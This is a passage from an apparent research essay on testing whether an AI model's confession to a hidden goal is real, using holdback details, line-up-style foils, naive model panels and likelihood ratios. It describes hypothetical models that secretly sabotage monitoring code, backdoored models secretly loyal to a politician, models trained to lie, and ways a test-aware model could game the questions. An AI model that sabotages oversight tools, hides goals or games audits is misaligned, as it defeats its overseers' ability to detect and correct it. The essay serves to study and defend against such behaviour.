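It is also harder to tell where a correct answer about an accidental trait came from. Plunkett and colleagues tested their models on new characters whose preferences they had not planted. The models' reports correlated at .46 and .40 with the weights they actually used, not far below the figures for the randomly planted weights. But common sense could have produced both the choices and the reports, as Atkinson and colleagues suspected in their similar experiment. Planting random weights ruled out that explanation, and an examiner investigating an accidental goal has no equivalent check.

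The examiner can at least hold back recorded facts instead of theories about them. The logs may not show why a model sabotaged the payroll system, but they show which line it changed. The model probably won't remember the change, so the examiner could show it the original code and ask where it would put a flaw. A goal-holder might well choose the same line. If the naive panel, given the same code and case information, rarely chose that line, a match would be evidence that the model shares a tendency with whatever wrote the flaw.

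According to the interrogation manual, the best detail is one the police do not yet know. The examiner could therefore also ask the model to predict something about its behaviour that nobody has checked, such as the kind of file in which it would never plant a flaw. They could then test the prediction on a fresh copy that has not seen the interview, so that the model cannot make it come true by changing how it acts. Nobody could have leaked the answer, but the naive panel should try to predict it too, to show how easy it was to guess. However, a model with a bad coding habit and no hidden goal might predict its own behaviour well enough to pass both tests.

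## How are equally plausible foils built and tested?

When an examiner turns a holdback detail into a multiple-choice question, how hard the detail is to guess depends on the foils. The examiner cannot easily judge the foils, because the examiner knows the true answer and has to imagine how the options look to someone who doesn't. Police have the same problem with line-ups, and computer security researchers have it with decoy passwords. Both groups test their options by counting how often people or programs without the secret knowledge pick the real one.

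### Mock witnesses and functional size

In a police line-up, a witness views a suspect among fillers, who are people the police know to be innocent. The fillers protect an innocent suspect only if they are believable alternatives. In a South African case from 1963, the police showed a witness who had described three Indian robbers a line-up of three Indian suspects and three white fillers. The court dismissed the identification because the witness had picked the only three people who matched the description. In *Lineup Construction and Lineup Fairness*, Malpass, Tredoux and McQuiston-Surrett compare such a line-up to an exam question whose wrong answers are so obviously false that anyone can answer it without knowing the subject.

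Doob and Kirshenbaum devised a test for this in 1973, while advising on a Canadian case. The witness could say only that the culprit was attractive, and had then picked a suspect whom independent raters found much more attractive than the fillers. Doob and Kirshenbaum showed a photograph of the line-up and the witness's description to people who had not seen the crime, now called mock witnesses. With twelve people in the line-up, about two of the 22 or 23 mock witnesses should have chosen the suspect by chance, but 14 did. The exact numbers are uncertain, since Tredoux (1999), in *Statistical Considerations when Determining Measures of Lineup Size and Lineup Bias*, gives 21 mock witnesses and a line-up of six.

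*Guidelines for empirically assessing the fairness of a lineup* (Wells, Leippe and Ostrom, 1979) turns the result of this test into a measure called functional size.

functional size = number of mock witnesses ÷ number who pick the suspect

If 60 of 100 people pick the suspect from a line-up of five, the line-up's functional size is 100 ÷ 60, or 1.67, so it protects an innocent suspect less well than a fair line-up of two.

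An examiner can calculate the functional size of a multiple-choice question by giving it to the naive panel and dividing 1 by the guess rate. The likelihood ratio for a correct answer is then the recall rate multiplied by the functional size. At a recall rate of 0.9, a functional size of 1.67 gives a ratio of only 1.5, compared with 4.5 for five equally plausible options.

Functional size ignores how the other choices are spread among the foils. Malpass (1981), in *Effective Size and Defendant Bias in Eyewitness Identification Lineups*, describes a five-person line-up in which 25 of 100 mock witnesses choose the suspect, 75 choose one foil and nobody chooses the other three. The functional size is 4, although only two people in the line-up are believable. Malpass proposed a second measure, effective size, which starts from the number of people in the line-up and subtracts an amount for each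 person who gets less than a fair share of the choices. This line-up has an effective size of 1.5.

In Malpass's example, the guess rate for the panel is 25 percent only because one foil is popular. If the suspect model had some reason to reject that foil, it would almost always pick the true answer.

Professionals often build biased line-ups. Steblay and Wells (2020), in *Assessment of Bias in Police Lineups*, analysed real line-ups from five field studies. Depending on the jurisdiction, between 33 and 68 percent were biased towards the suspect, and in 20 percent the suspect got less than a fair share of the choices. Detailed descriptions exposed more bias than brief ones, so a line-up can look fair only because the mock witnesses knew too little. A panel of models should therefore get everything the suspect model knows.

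Most police choose lineup fillers who look like the suspect, but this can make the suspect stand out, because the suspect may then have the most typical face in the lineup. Malpass and colleagues prefer fillers who fit the witness's description but otherwise differ from one another. Someone who has only the description then cannot tell the suspect from the fillers, but a witness who remembers the face still can.

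For an examiner, the equivalent of the description is the information the model already has from the case file, the question and its own confession. Every option should fit all of that information but otherwise differ clearly from the others.

### Decoy passwords

A thief who steals a website's password file can often work out the passwords in it. In *Honeywords*, Juels and Rivest (2013) proposed storing each user's real password among decoys, and suggested 19 decoys per user. Trying to log in with a decoy sets off an alarm. A separate computer records only the real password's position in the list, so the stolen file doesn't reveal which password is real.

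Juels and Rivest judge a method of generating decoys by its flatness, the highest chance any attacker could have of picking the real password. With 20 equally convincing passwords, flatness is 5 percent. Functional size instead measures how well an ordinary group of people guesses. A model whose goal is to make the examiner believe its confession is more like the attacker than like that group.

How well decoys work therefore depends on whom researchers test them against. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) lists four levels of attacker that researchers commonly use. The weakest doesn't know that decoys exist, while the strongest knows exactly how the system works and has both statistical tools for filtering out decoys and large collections of real passwords. A model taking a multiple-choice test is closer to the strongest attacker, because the format reveals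 that most of the options are false and the model's training data probably includes many thousands of exam questions.

An examiner also needs better decoys than a website does. Juels and Rivest note that decoys can be useful even if they catch a thief only 25 percent of the time, because one alarm may be enough to reveal the theft. But foils that weak would let a model with no hidden goal pick the true answer 75 percent of the time. If a model with the goal recalled the answer 90 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio would be just 1.2.

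Later research suggests that the source of the decoys matters most. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* found that when software had generated the real password, the best existing methods produced decoys that were too easy to recognise. Only decoys from the same generator were convincing.

Adjei and Vargas Martin, in *Making the Memorable Unguessable*, went further and generated all 20 passwords before the real one was chosen. Their program combines fragments of the user's personal information with a random digit and symbol. The user picks one password, and the other 19 become decoys. Attack programs given the method did only slightly better than chance. However, 850 of the 1,000 user records were synthetic, so the experiment might have missed patterns in people's password preferences.

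Researchers can make foils equally plausible by choosing the true detail at random. In *Evaluative Observation in a Concealed Information Test* (Ambach, Assmann and colleagues, 2019), students "stole" nine objects from an office, one from each of nine groups of five. The researchers randomised which object each student took, and the other four in each group became the foils. Nobody could beat one in five on average by studying the objects, because each of the five was equally likely to be the stolen one.

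Researchers who plant a goal in a model can make the foils equally plausible by writing five possible triggers and training in one at random. An examiner investigating an accidental goal can't do this, because the true trigger existed before anyone wrote the foils. The examiner can only write foils by imitating the process that might have produced the trigger, then test how well the imitation worked.

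### Finding the answer in the options alone

The small model that Chandak and colleagues tested beat chance without seeing the questions. People who write multiple-choice questions usually start from the true answer and then invent alternatives, which can leave clues about which answer is true.

Suppose a model sabotages only Python files of more than 400 lines, and the examiner makes each foil by changing one part of the truth:

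- Python files of more than 400 lines
- Python files of more than 200 lines
- Python files of more than 800 lines
- Java files of more than 400 lines
- Ruby files of more than 400 lines

Python is the most common language in the list and 400 is the most common length. Only the first option has both, so a model could pick it out without knowing the question. A suspect can end up with the most typical face in a line-up in the same way. The examiner can avoid this problem by using five different languages and five different lengths, as long as the true pair doesn't stand out in some other way.

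Style may also reveal the true detail. German police must digitally alter the photographs of line-up fillers so that nobody can recognise them, and this often leaves blurring or double edges. The suspect's photograph may then be the only untouched one. Menne, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data*, found that mock witnesses judging such line-ups were more likely to single out the suspect. A true detail could stand out in the same way if an examiner copied it from an engineer's bug report and asked a language model to write the foils.

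### A procedure for writing and testing the options

An examiner could combine these methods as follows.

1. Decide what type of detail to ask about, and how specific it should be, before writing any options. In *It’s a match!?*, for example, the foils for "May" were June, August, September and October, while the foils for "May 26" were other days in May.

2. Collect possible foils from a process that could have produced the true detail. For a planted detail, use the list from which the researchers drew it. For an accidental one, give the case file to several goal-free models and ask each for many possible answers. The best foils are false answers that these models suggest about as often as the true one.

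3. Have one writer, who does not know which option is true, reword all five. They should match in length, grammar, tone and how serious the behaviour sounds.

4. Put the options in a new random order for each run, and keep the answer from whoever asks the questions. Every position must be possible. In the line-ups that Steblay and Wells used, a computer placed the suspect at random but never first, so anyone who knew this could have ignored the first photograph.

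5. Ask the open question and record the answer before showing any options.

6. Show the naive panel the options alone, then give other runs the question as well, and others the full case file. Malpass and colleagues recommend a similar series for line-ups, beginning with no description at all. If the panel can find the true answer from the options alone, the wording is probably at fault. If it succeeds only with the case file, the detail follows too easily from what the model has been told.

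7. Replace foils that the panel hardly ever chooses, and any that attracts far more than its share. If the panel chooses the true answer too often, look for stronger foils.

8. Test the new set on panel models that took no part in the earlier rounds, and calculate the guess rate only from their answers.

A small panel can lead the examiner to reject good foils at the seventh step. Tredoux considers a line-up of ten people, 30 mock witnesses, and a rule that rejects any filler who gets less than 67 percent of a fair share of the choices. Even if everyone chose at random, the rule would reject any particular filler 41 percent of the time. With five options and 100 independent answers, the same rule would reject a good foil only about 5 percent of the time.

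### A worked example

Suppose the model in the sabotage case weakens monitoring tools only in code that runs overnight. The examiner has confirmed this and wants to ask when the model planted the flaws. The true option is "When the code was due to run overnight". The table shows four poor foils and what is wrong with them, followed by four better ones.

| Poor foil | What gives it away | Better foil | Why a saboteur might prefer this |
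|---|---|---|---|
| In certain situations | It is much vaguer than the true option | When the code was needed before a deadline | Reviewers would be in a hurry |
| When the code controlled a nuclear reactor | The company writes no such code | When the code was written for another team | Its own team would not look at the code again |
| When the file name began with a vowel | It would not help a saboteur | When the code was copied from another project | The original author might get the blame |
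| When the code was due to run at midday | It is the opposite of the true option, so the question must be about time of day | When the code was used by few people | Few people would notice a fault |

A model with no hidden goal can immediately rule out the first three poor foils. That leaves midday and overnight, and a saboteur would obviously prefer overnight, when fewer people are watching. In the better set, every option has eight words, begins the same way and gives the saboteur some cover.

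The better set might still fail with the panel. Suppose the panel gives 100 independent answers: 40 for overnight, 35 for the deadline, 15 for few people, 6 for the copied code and 4 for the other team. The functional size is only 2.5. The examiner could replace the two weakest foils with "When the code was exempt from automatic testing" and "When the code was added during a holiday". If a fresh panel chooses overnight 24 times out of 100, the functional size is about 4.2. At a recall rate of 0.9, the likelihood ratio for a correct answer rises from 2.25 to 3.75.

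Sometimes no replacement will help, because the true detail is the best guess. If most goal-free models would name overnight code without seeing any options, the foils would have to be just as obvious. There may not be four other answers that obvious, in which case the examiner should drop the question.

Foils can also be too close to the truth. *It's a match!?* describes an experiment in which witnesses saw the culprit's face among very similar ones, and the usual difference between their responses to the true face and to the others almost disappeared. A model with a hidden goal might be able to report only that it acts when nobody is around, and so wrongly choose the holiday over the night. The examiner should try the question on model organisms with similar triggers, to check that better foils haven't lowered the recall rate as much as the guess rate.

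### Who belongs on the panel?

The panel is meant to show how the suspect model would answer without the hidden goal. The closest substitutes are earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saved during training. They share much of its knowledge and many of its habits. But the developer may not know when an accidental goal arose, and a checkpoint that already had the goal would make the guess rate look too high. That error would at least make the examiner trust the confession too little rather than too much. A very early checkpoint avoids the problem but may be much worse at guessing.

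The developer could also train a benign twin from the same base model, leaving out whatever seems to have caused the goal. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with known secrets in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained a model to act as though it knew the user's gender while denying that it did, then tested it and the original model on two-option questions whose correct answer depended on that gender. The original model scored near chance, while the trained one did much better. A twin is harder to make for an accidental goal, because the developer has to know roughly which part of the training to change.

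Models from other developers have not been through the suspect's training, so they are less likely to share its goal. But they may know less about the company's software or have different ideas about what an AI would hide. The panel should include the most capable of these models available, along with checkpoints and twins if the developer can supply them.

Every model on the panel needs the same information and incentives as the suspect. When Cywiński and colleagues tested whether other models could discover the secrets, they told those models what type of secret to look for, because a single guess would otherwise have been unlikely to be right. A suspect model usually knows at least that much from the examiner's questions, so a panel without this information would guess too badly for a fair comparison.

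Menne and colleagues found that the altered photographs made line-ups unfair when the researchers told witnesses that one photograph might stand out and discouraged them from rejecting the whole line-up. Under ordinary instructions, real witnesses to a staged crime showed no such bias, probably because they were comparing faces with a memory instead of looking for the odd one out. Mock witnesses may therefore exaggerate how unfair a line-up is. This matters less here because a goal-free model has no memory to consult and can improve its chance of passing by looking for the odd one out, so the panel should look for it too.

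### How many answers are enough?

If a panel gives 100 independent answers to an open question and all are wrong, its guess rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With a recall rate of 0.9, the examiner can then claim a likelihood ratio of at most about 30 for that detail. The true ratio might be far higher, but the examiner would need about 300 answers, all wrong, to claim a ratio of 90.

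A fair question with five options should produce about 20 correct answers in 100. A result of exactly 20 is compatible with a guess rate from about 13 to 29 percent, and so with a likelihood ratio from 3 to 7. Estimates from smaller panels are less certain. In an example from Tredoux, 8 of 21 mock witnesses choose the suspect from a line-up of six. This is 38 percent, more than double the fair share, but the 95 percent confidence interval is 17 to 59 percent. The functional size could be from 1.7 to 5.9, so the line-up might be nearly fair or very unfair.

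All these calculations assume that the answers are independent, as if each came from a different person. Running one model 100 times doesn't meet this assumption, because the runs share the same training and the model may give the same guess nearly every time. The examiner would learn a lot about that model but very little about whether a slightly different one would guess "overnight".

If the examiner asks ten models ten times each, and each model always repeats the same wrong answer, the 100 answers contain only ten independent results. The upper limit on the guess rate then rises from 3 percent to 26 percent, and the highest likelihood ratio the examiner can claim falls from 30 to about 3.5. Real models vary more than this between runs, so the correct values would normally fall between these extremes. But even ten different models may not be fully independent, because their developers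 train them on much of the same text.

The right test would be to repeatedly run a perfect copy of the suspect without its goal, but no developer can be sure of having one. As a practical compromise, the examiner can train several twins with different random settings, add other developers' models, and report each model's guess rate separately, since an average would hide a model that guessed correctly every time.

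### What can still go wrong

Rewording all the options may not remove every trace of how the examiner wrote them. The examiner could check by writing several hundred practice questions the same way as the real ones, starting from a true detail and inventing foils. They could then train a model to pick the true option from the options alone, without seeing the question, and test it on new sets. If the model is right clearly more than one time in five, the examiner's method is leaving clues. A poor score is only weak evidence that there are no clues, because a better model might find some.

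A suspect has more chance to notice such habits over a whole interview than in a single question. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* describes a similar imbalance with decoy passwords. The website has to infer which generator made a user's password from that password alone, while an attacker may have many of the user's passwords and infer the generator more accurately, which makes the decoys less convincing. A model that has seen ten questions may likewise work out how the examiner chooses foils, so the panel should take the whole test in the same order as the suspect.

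The panel may also be weaker than the suspect, and even its highest guess rate cannot show what a more capable model would do.

An examiner who has misunderstood an accidental goal may also list the true detail as a foil. For example, a model might target code that few people use, and that code might happen to run overnight. The logs would fit both explanations. If the examiner marks "overnight" as true and "used by few people" as a foil, a model that honestly reports its goal will fail the question.

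Police largely avoid this by choosing fillers they already know are innocent, so a witness who picks one must be mistaken. The examiner needs equally good evidence that each foil is false. For triggers, the examiner could give a fresh copy of the suspect model many coding tasks that vary one condition at a time, such as rarely used code that runs during the day. If the copy plants flaws in that code too, "used by few people" cannot serve as a foil. Finding no flaws would be weaker evidence, because the model might recognise the test and behave well.

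The examiner could also add "none of these" to every question. A goal-holder needs a way to say that the examiner's theory is wrong, just as a witness at a line-up can say that the culprit is not there. One or two questions could contain only foils. A goal-holder that knows its trigger should reject them all, while a goal-free model may choose the most plausible one. But a goal-free model could also suspect a trick and answer "none of these", so the examiner would have to measure how often the panel does so before treating that answer as evidence.

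## What happens to the test as models become more capable?

A more capable model should be better at guessing details that follow from what it knows, but no better at guessing details that researchers chose at random and kept secret. The test will therefore tend to get weaker for goals that arose by accident. It can stay as strong as it is now for planted goals, provided that models with those goals still recall the details.

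### The most that any model could guess

Suppose a model with no hidden goal has read the case file and has to name the trigger for the sabotage. An ideal reasoner would name the trigger that is most probable given the file and everything else it knows. If that trigger has a probability of 0.45, even the ideal reasoner will be right in only 45 percent of such cases.

highest possible guess rate = probability of the likeliest detail, given everything the model can observe

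Real models fall short of this limit because they miss or misjudge clues, so better reasoning brings them closer to it. The limit rises only when the model gets more information, such as a new paper or a bug report in a folder it can search.

Suppose researchers list 1,024 possible triggers, choose one with ten coin tosses and never reveal it. Each trigger then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the one chosen, whatever else the model knows. A model that has memorised the whole list guesses no better than one that always names the first item. For any current or future model with a recall rate of 0.9, a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 922, which raises a 1 percent prior to 90 percent.

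The limit is an average over many cases, so a better reasoner can do worse on a particular detail, as in the earlier example of a model that avoids telling users to see a doctor.

Blandfort and Pawar give some evidence of how far current models are from the limit. When models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about AI agents in general had an average correlation of +0.28 with a model's real behaviour. The average measured behaviour of the other models predicted it much better, with an average correlation of +0.53. The table shows five of the nine evaluations.

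| Behaviour | Prediction about AI agents in general | Average behaviour of other models |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating for points in an exam | +0.38 | +0.89 |
| Lying under pressure | +0.37 | +0.73 |
| Giving in to a mistaken correction | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Serious misconduct such as blackmail | +0.27 | +0.30 |
| Breaking an airline's policy | −0.09 | −0.09 |

Models behave alike in the first three rows but don't yet predict this shared behaviour well, so a better reasoner could improve a lot there. In the last row, other models' behaviour is useless for predicting a given model's, so understanding AI systems in general would probably not help. The second column isn't a strict limit, since a model under questioning would not have all these measurements and might have other clues.

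### A secret that lasted 26 years

Some details look random but are not. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations that computers use to check digital signatures. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains that each curve came with a "seed", a number that determines part of the equation. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. The seed for the curve P-256 is 160 bits long, so it is one of about 10⁴⁸ possible numbers.

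Some cryptographers suspected that the NSA had picked seeds that produced curves it could break. They had some reason to, because the agency had put a backdoor in another standard (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who produced the seeds, said he had made them from a humorous English sentence but had forgotten the wording. People tried to find the sentence and failed.

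In October 2026, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the sentence. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the model solved it in under 30 minutes. According to *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026), Claude guessed that the NSA had used an ordinary random number generator from a 1990s programming library, and wrote a program to look for signs of one. In some seeds, every 32-bit block began with a zero. The probability of this happening by chance was 1 in 5,810, but one common generator always does it. That generator can also be run backwards as easily as forwards, so Claude could trace seeds back to its starting number, which was the time on the computer's clock.

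*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) reproduced the result. The seed for P-256 came from a run that started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda calculates that someone free to choose any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves, would have had only about a billion options (barely 30 bits) instead of 10⁴⁸. That is too few to hide a backdoor, which is good news for cryptography but a warning for anyone who generates holdback details. How hard a detail is to guess depends on how many results the process could have produced, however random the result looks.

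This task differed from a confession test because Claude was breaking a code and could check each idea against the seeds it had. A model guessing a holdback detail should get no such feedback. Cook adds that the search took a lot of brute force as well as some cleverness.

Still, the people who searched for the sentence were somewhat like a naive panel that never gives a correct answer. An examiner who relied on their record would have put the guess rate near zero, and that estimate would have been wrong for the next guesser. Solinas's mistake also shows that insiders can misremember. If an examiner had asked how the NSA made the seeds, the person who made them would have failed the question and a model with no inside knowledge would have passed.

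On its 876th attempt, the run that produced the P-256 seed had already found another seed that met every known requirement. The NSA skipped it and used the seed from the 1,842nd attempt, and Valsorda found no good explanation for this. So even someone who knew the generator and the exact starting second would have predicted the wrong seed.

### How a planted detail could lose its randomness

Researchers could make a similar mistake when they plant a goal. Suppose their program chooses each detail from 1,024 options, using a random number generator seeded with the time in seconds. If the model knows the program's code and the hour in which it ran, there are only 3,600 possible seeds. This hardly helps it guess the first detail, because the results from those seeds are spread over all 1,024 options.

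But if the examiner then mentions the first detail in a follow-up question, a model that can run code can discard every starting second that would have produced a different detail. On average, three or four wrong starting seconds will remain alongside the right one, so the model can guess the second detail about 28 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio for that answer falls from 922 to about 3. Once the model knows two of the details, it can almost certainly work out all the others.

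Coin tosses and cryptographic random number generators avoid this problem. Asking a language model to pick something at random does not, because models pick some answers more often than others.

### Other advantages of newer models

Newer models can be trained on more research about hidden goals. Cooney and colleagues, for example, released the questions they used to interrogate their model organisms and printed the instructions that define each hidden behaviour. A developer's next model may therefore have been trained on both the questions and the answers. The examiner could measure the effect of this exposure by asking the naive panel about published hidden goals before the interview. Training on published research would not help a model guess the result of an unpublished random draw.

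Newer models also seem to notice tests more often. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's November safety report on its new models, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when someone was evaluating it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the equivalent report on an earlier model, has a section on "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test instead of the task. Neither report measures whether noticing a test helps a model guess withheld details, but it plausibly could.

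For example, a careful examiner might drop every question whose true answer is the panel's favourite. A model that recognises the test and knows this rule can eliminate the most obvious option. If each question has five options that are otherwise equally plausible, the model's chance of guessing correctly rises from 20 to 25 percent. In the five-question test with a pass mark of four, its chance of passing rises from 0.7 to 1.6 percent, and the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 137 to 59. To allow for this, the examiner should tell the panel how the questions were chosen.

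The hardest problem may be finding a panel good enough to stand in for the suspect. If the suspect is the most capable model in existence, every panel member from another developer will be weaker. Outside examiners are at a particular disadvantage because developers have unreleased models, such as the one that traced the seeds. If the panel's guess rate is 0.2 and the suspect's would be 0.6 without a hidden goal, the examiner's likelihood ratio will be three times too high.

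The developer can narrow this gap with a benign twin. An outside examiner could give the panel more help than the suspect gets, such as more time, programming tools or the chance to pool ideas. This might make up for the panel's weaker reasoning, but nobody can be sure without testing a model as capable as the suspect.

### Why the test might hold up

More capable models could also help the examiner by thinking of false alternatives (foils) that a person would miss and by spotting clues that give away the true answer. But better foils don't help with open questions, and they can't hide a true answer that is more obvious than any alternative. A suspect more capable than the model that wrote the foils may also find clues that the writer overlooked.

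Models that have hidden goals may become better at recalling them. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms on two recent Qwen models that reason in writing before they answer. One had learned that its user was female and that it should deny knowing this. When the user asked it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasoned that it should use the feminine form and wrote "je suis allée". The organisms with this kind of secret used it in unfamiliar tasks much more reliably than older open models that other researchers had trained to keep a similar secret. The difference may be partly due to Cooney and colleagues' different training method, so it is weak evidence that recall improves with capability.

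Better recall also has limited value if recall is already good. Raising it from 90 to 100 percent increases the likelihood ratio of a correct answer by only a ninth, while a rise in the guess rate from 5 to 45 percent divides the ratio by nine. But if only 30 percent of goal-holders can currently name their trigger, raising this to 90 percent would triple the ratio.

An honest goal-free model might say that it doesn't know, which would lower the guess rate. However, the models that matter here have already confessed to a goal they don't have, so they are probably less likely to admit ignorance. Suppose half of the panel declines to answer and the other half is right 60 percent of the time. The panel's overall guess rate is 30 percent, but a suspect that is willing to guess would be right 60 percent of the time. The examiner should therefore require every panel model to give its best guess.

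### What the evidence shows so far

Experiments on real models have given mixed results so far. In the study by Cooney and colleagues, two Qwen models, both newer than Llama 3.3 70B, falsely confessed far less often than it did. But Qwen and Llama come from different developers, who may have trained their models to talk about themselves differently. The two Qwen models share a developer, and they show no sign of a decline between generations. The older one falsely confessed on 1 of 160 questions and the newer one on 4.

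Blandfort and Pawar detected no improvement in frontier models' descriptions of themselves, but they write that these models did get better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general. A model with no hidden goal would use that second ability to guess the details that would confirm a confession. They chose their prompt wording using only the smaller models, but a separate check suggested that adjusting it for each frontier model would have made little difference.

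Neither study measured guess rates, which could rise while false confessions fall. A confession with a correct detail might then become more convincing overall. Suppose half of the copies with a hidden goal confess when asked, and 90 percent of those give the correct detail. With an older model, 20 percent of goal-free copies also confess, and 20 percent of those guess the detail. The likelihood ratio is 2.5 for the confession and 4.5 for the detail, or about 11 together. With a newer model, only 2 percent of goal-free copies confess, but 80 percent of those guess the detail. The ratios are then 25 and 1.1, or about 28 together. The combined evidence is stronger, although the detail now adds almost nothing.

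The test depends on false confessions staying rare when the model has something to gain. Cooney and colleagues did not offer their models payment, and a newer model might confess more readily if it expected payment.

### When a question stops being useful

The table shows how three hypothetical levels of capability might affect an interview about the sabotaged code, using guess rates invented for illustration. Each cell gives a guess rate, followed by the probability that the model has the hidden goal after one correct answer. The recall rate is 0.9 throughout, and the prior, which takes the confession into account, is 10 percent.

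| Detail | Weaker model | Middle model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It sabotages monitoring tools | 0.30, 25% | 0.60, 14% | 0.85, 11% |
| It acts on code that runs overnight | 0.05, 67% | 0.20, 33% | 0.45, 18% |
| It would put the flaw on a particular line | 0.01, 91% | 0.03, 77% | 0.10, 50% |
| Planted detail, one of 1,024 | 0.001, 99% | 0.001, 99% | 0.001, 99% |

Suppose the developer will act only if the probability of a hidden goal reaches 50 percent. From a prior of 10 percent, this takes a likelihood ratio of at least 9, so with a recall rate of 0.9 the guess rate can be no higher than 0.1. A correct answer to the question about monitoring tools is not enough on its own with either model. The question about overnight code is enough only with the weaker model, and the question about the line is just enough with the stronger one. If only half of models with a hidden goal would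 choose the same line again, a correct answer from the stronger model would raise the probability to only 36 percent. The question about the planted detail is enough with both models, but it can't be used to test for a goal that arose by accident.

Asking more questions can help until the guess rate reaches the recall rate. With the stronger model, four correct answers to independent questions as hard as the one about overnight code would raise the probability to 64 percent. If the questions were as easy as the one about monitoring tools, it would take 39 correct answers in a row to reach 50 percent, and a model with the goal would manage this less than 2 percent of the time. Once the two rates are equal, further correct answers don't raise the probability at all.

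### How to measure the trend

Researchers could find out whether guess rates are rising by repeating the naive-panel experiment described earlier on each new model from several developers, using the same unpublished cases each time. Comparing successive models from the same developer would help separate the effect of capability from differences in how companies train.

The cases should again include both natural details, from behaviours that nobody planted, and random ones. If each random detail has 1,024 equally likely options, a model that answers 100 separate questions about them will get two or more right by chance in fewer than one in 200 such tests. If a new model does so, the researchers should suspect a leak or a weak random number generator. If guess rates rise for the natural details and stay flat for the random ones, better reasoning or wider knowledge is the more likely explanation.

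Detecting a change in the guess rate between generations would take many more cases than most experiments so far have used. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 percent, researchers would need about 290 separate details for each generation, or fewer if both generations answer the same ones. They would also have to plant the same goals in each generation's base model and measure the recall rate, because the check gets weaker only if guessing improves faster than recall.

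The lie-detection study by Cooney and colleagues shows that such a comparison is feasible but needs realistic cases. They tested four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When they instructed the models to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. But on models trained to lie, the typical accuracy of the three detectors that do not read the model's written reasoning fell from 81–85 percent to 50–65 percent, where 50 percent is chance. Likewise, a trend in how well models guess planted details might not hold for goals that nobody planted.

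## What else could support a confession whose details are guessable?

If a model with no hidden goal could have guessed the details of a confession, the examiner needs other evidence. The model that confessed might reveal a fact that nobody knew, it might behave as it confessed when someone recreates the trigger, or its internal activity might show signs of the goal. Each of these is weak evidence if a model with no hidden goal would often produce it too.

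### Facts that nobody knew

Suppose the model in the sabotage case names a file that nobody knew was flawed, and an engineer then finds a flaw in it. The examiner cannot have leaked this fact, just as the police cannot have leaked the location of a weapon they hadn't found before the suspect told them where it was.

Examiners still have to make sure the fact was new. Jeffrey Deskovic, who was innocent, seemed to tell police about a Gatorade bottle the day before they found its cap. Before the interview, examiners should therefore write down everything the company knows, and they should record the model's claim before anyone starts looking for evidence of it.

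A model with no hidden goal could infer or find even a new fact. It could reason that someone who sabotaged logging software would also sabotage alerts. If it can read the company's code, it could search for a flaw and claim to have planted it. The flaw would be real, but that wouldn't show that the model had planted it.

Suppose 40 of the company's 2,000 files contain a suspicious flaw, and 30 of those are among its 100 monitoring files. Suppose also that a model with the hidden goal names a flawed file 60 percent of the time, because it probably can't remember planting the flaws and has to work out where it would have put them.

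| What a goal-free model can do | Chance that it names a flawed file | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any file at random | 2% | 30 |
| Pick a monitoring file at random | 30% | 2 |
| Search the code for flaws | 90% | 0.7 |

In the last row, a correct answer counts slightly against the confession. The examiner should cut off access to the code before asking the question, and ask the naive panel the same question under the same conditions.

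### Paying only for verified new facts

If a developer pays only for new facts that prove true, a model earns nothing for a bare admission, but it can still profit by guessing when wrong guesses carry no penalty. At $1,000 per verified fact, a model that guesses correctly 5 percent of the time earns an average of $50 per guess.

The developer could instead set aside some money for the model at the start and deduct a penalty for each false claim. If *g* is the probability that a guess is right, guessing is profitable only when:

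*g* × payment > (1 − *g*) × penalty

With a payment of $1,000 and a penalty of $250, a model breaks even if it guesses right 20 percent of the time. A model that is right 5 percent of the time would lose $187.50 per guess on average, while one that is right 60 percent of the time would gain $500. This should discourage poor guessers, provided that they care about the money and know how often they are wrong, but it will not discourage a model that can find the answers by searching.

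The payment also gives a model a reason to plant a flaw and then reveal it. The developer should therefore pay only for flaws that its version history shows existed before the offer. This would not fully solve the problem that Transformer's article raised, because a model that expects an offer could sabotage its work now and save the evidence.

### Trying the confessed trigger

If a model confesses to acting a certain way under certain conditions, the examiner can create those conditions and see whether it does. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) shows why this test is useful and how it can mislead.

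The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be secretly loyal to one politician. They trained the models to encourage violence, sabotage or other extreme acts when a user with extreme views wanted to help that politician, and to refuse if the user was not extreme or supported someone else. On new test conversations, all three models showed the loyalty about 70 percent of the time when the user had extreme views and supported the chosen politician, at most 2.5 percent of the time when the user was not extreme, and at most 1 percent when the politician was a different one.

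An outsider would have struggled to discover the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of questioning the models, including asking directly and writing the start of the answer for them. None of these revealed the loyalty when the questioner did not know which politician was involved, even if the questioner knew the trigger. When the questioner knew the politician's name, direct questions revealed it 7 to 17 percent of the time. Checking every plausible pair of politician and trigger would take a very large number of tests. A confession that names both reduces the search to a single test, so it can be useful even if its details were easy to guess.

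The researchers then gave both facts to an automated auditor, which played an angry supporter of the politician in 20 conversations with each model. The trained models, from smallest to largest, showed the loyalty in 40, 50 and 40 percent of these conversations. A 7-billion-parameter version that had not practised refusing showed it in 70 percent.

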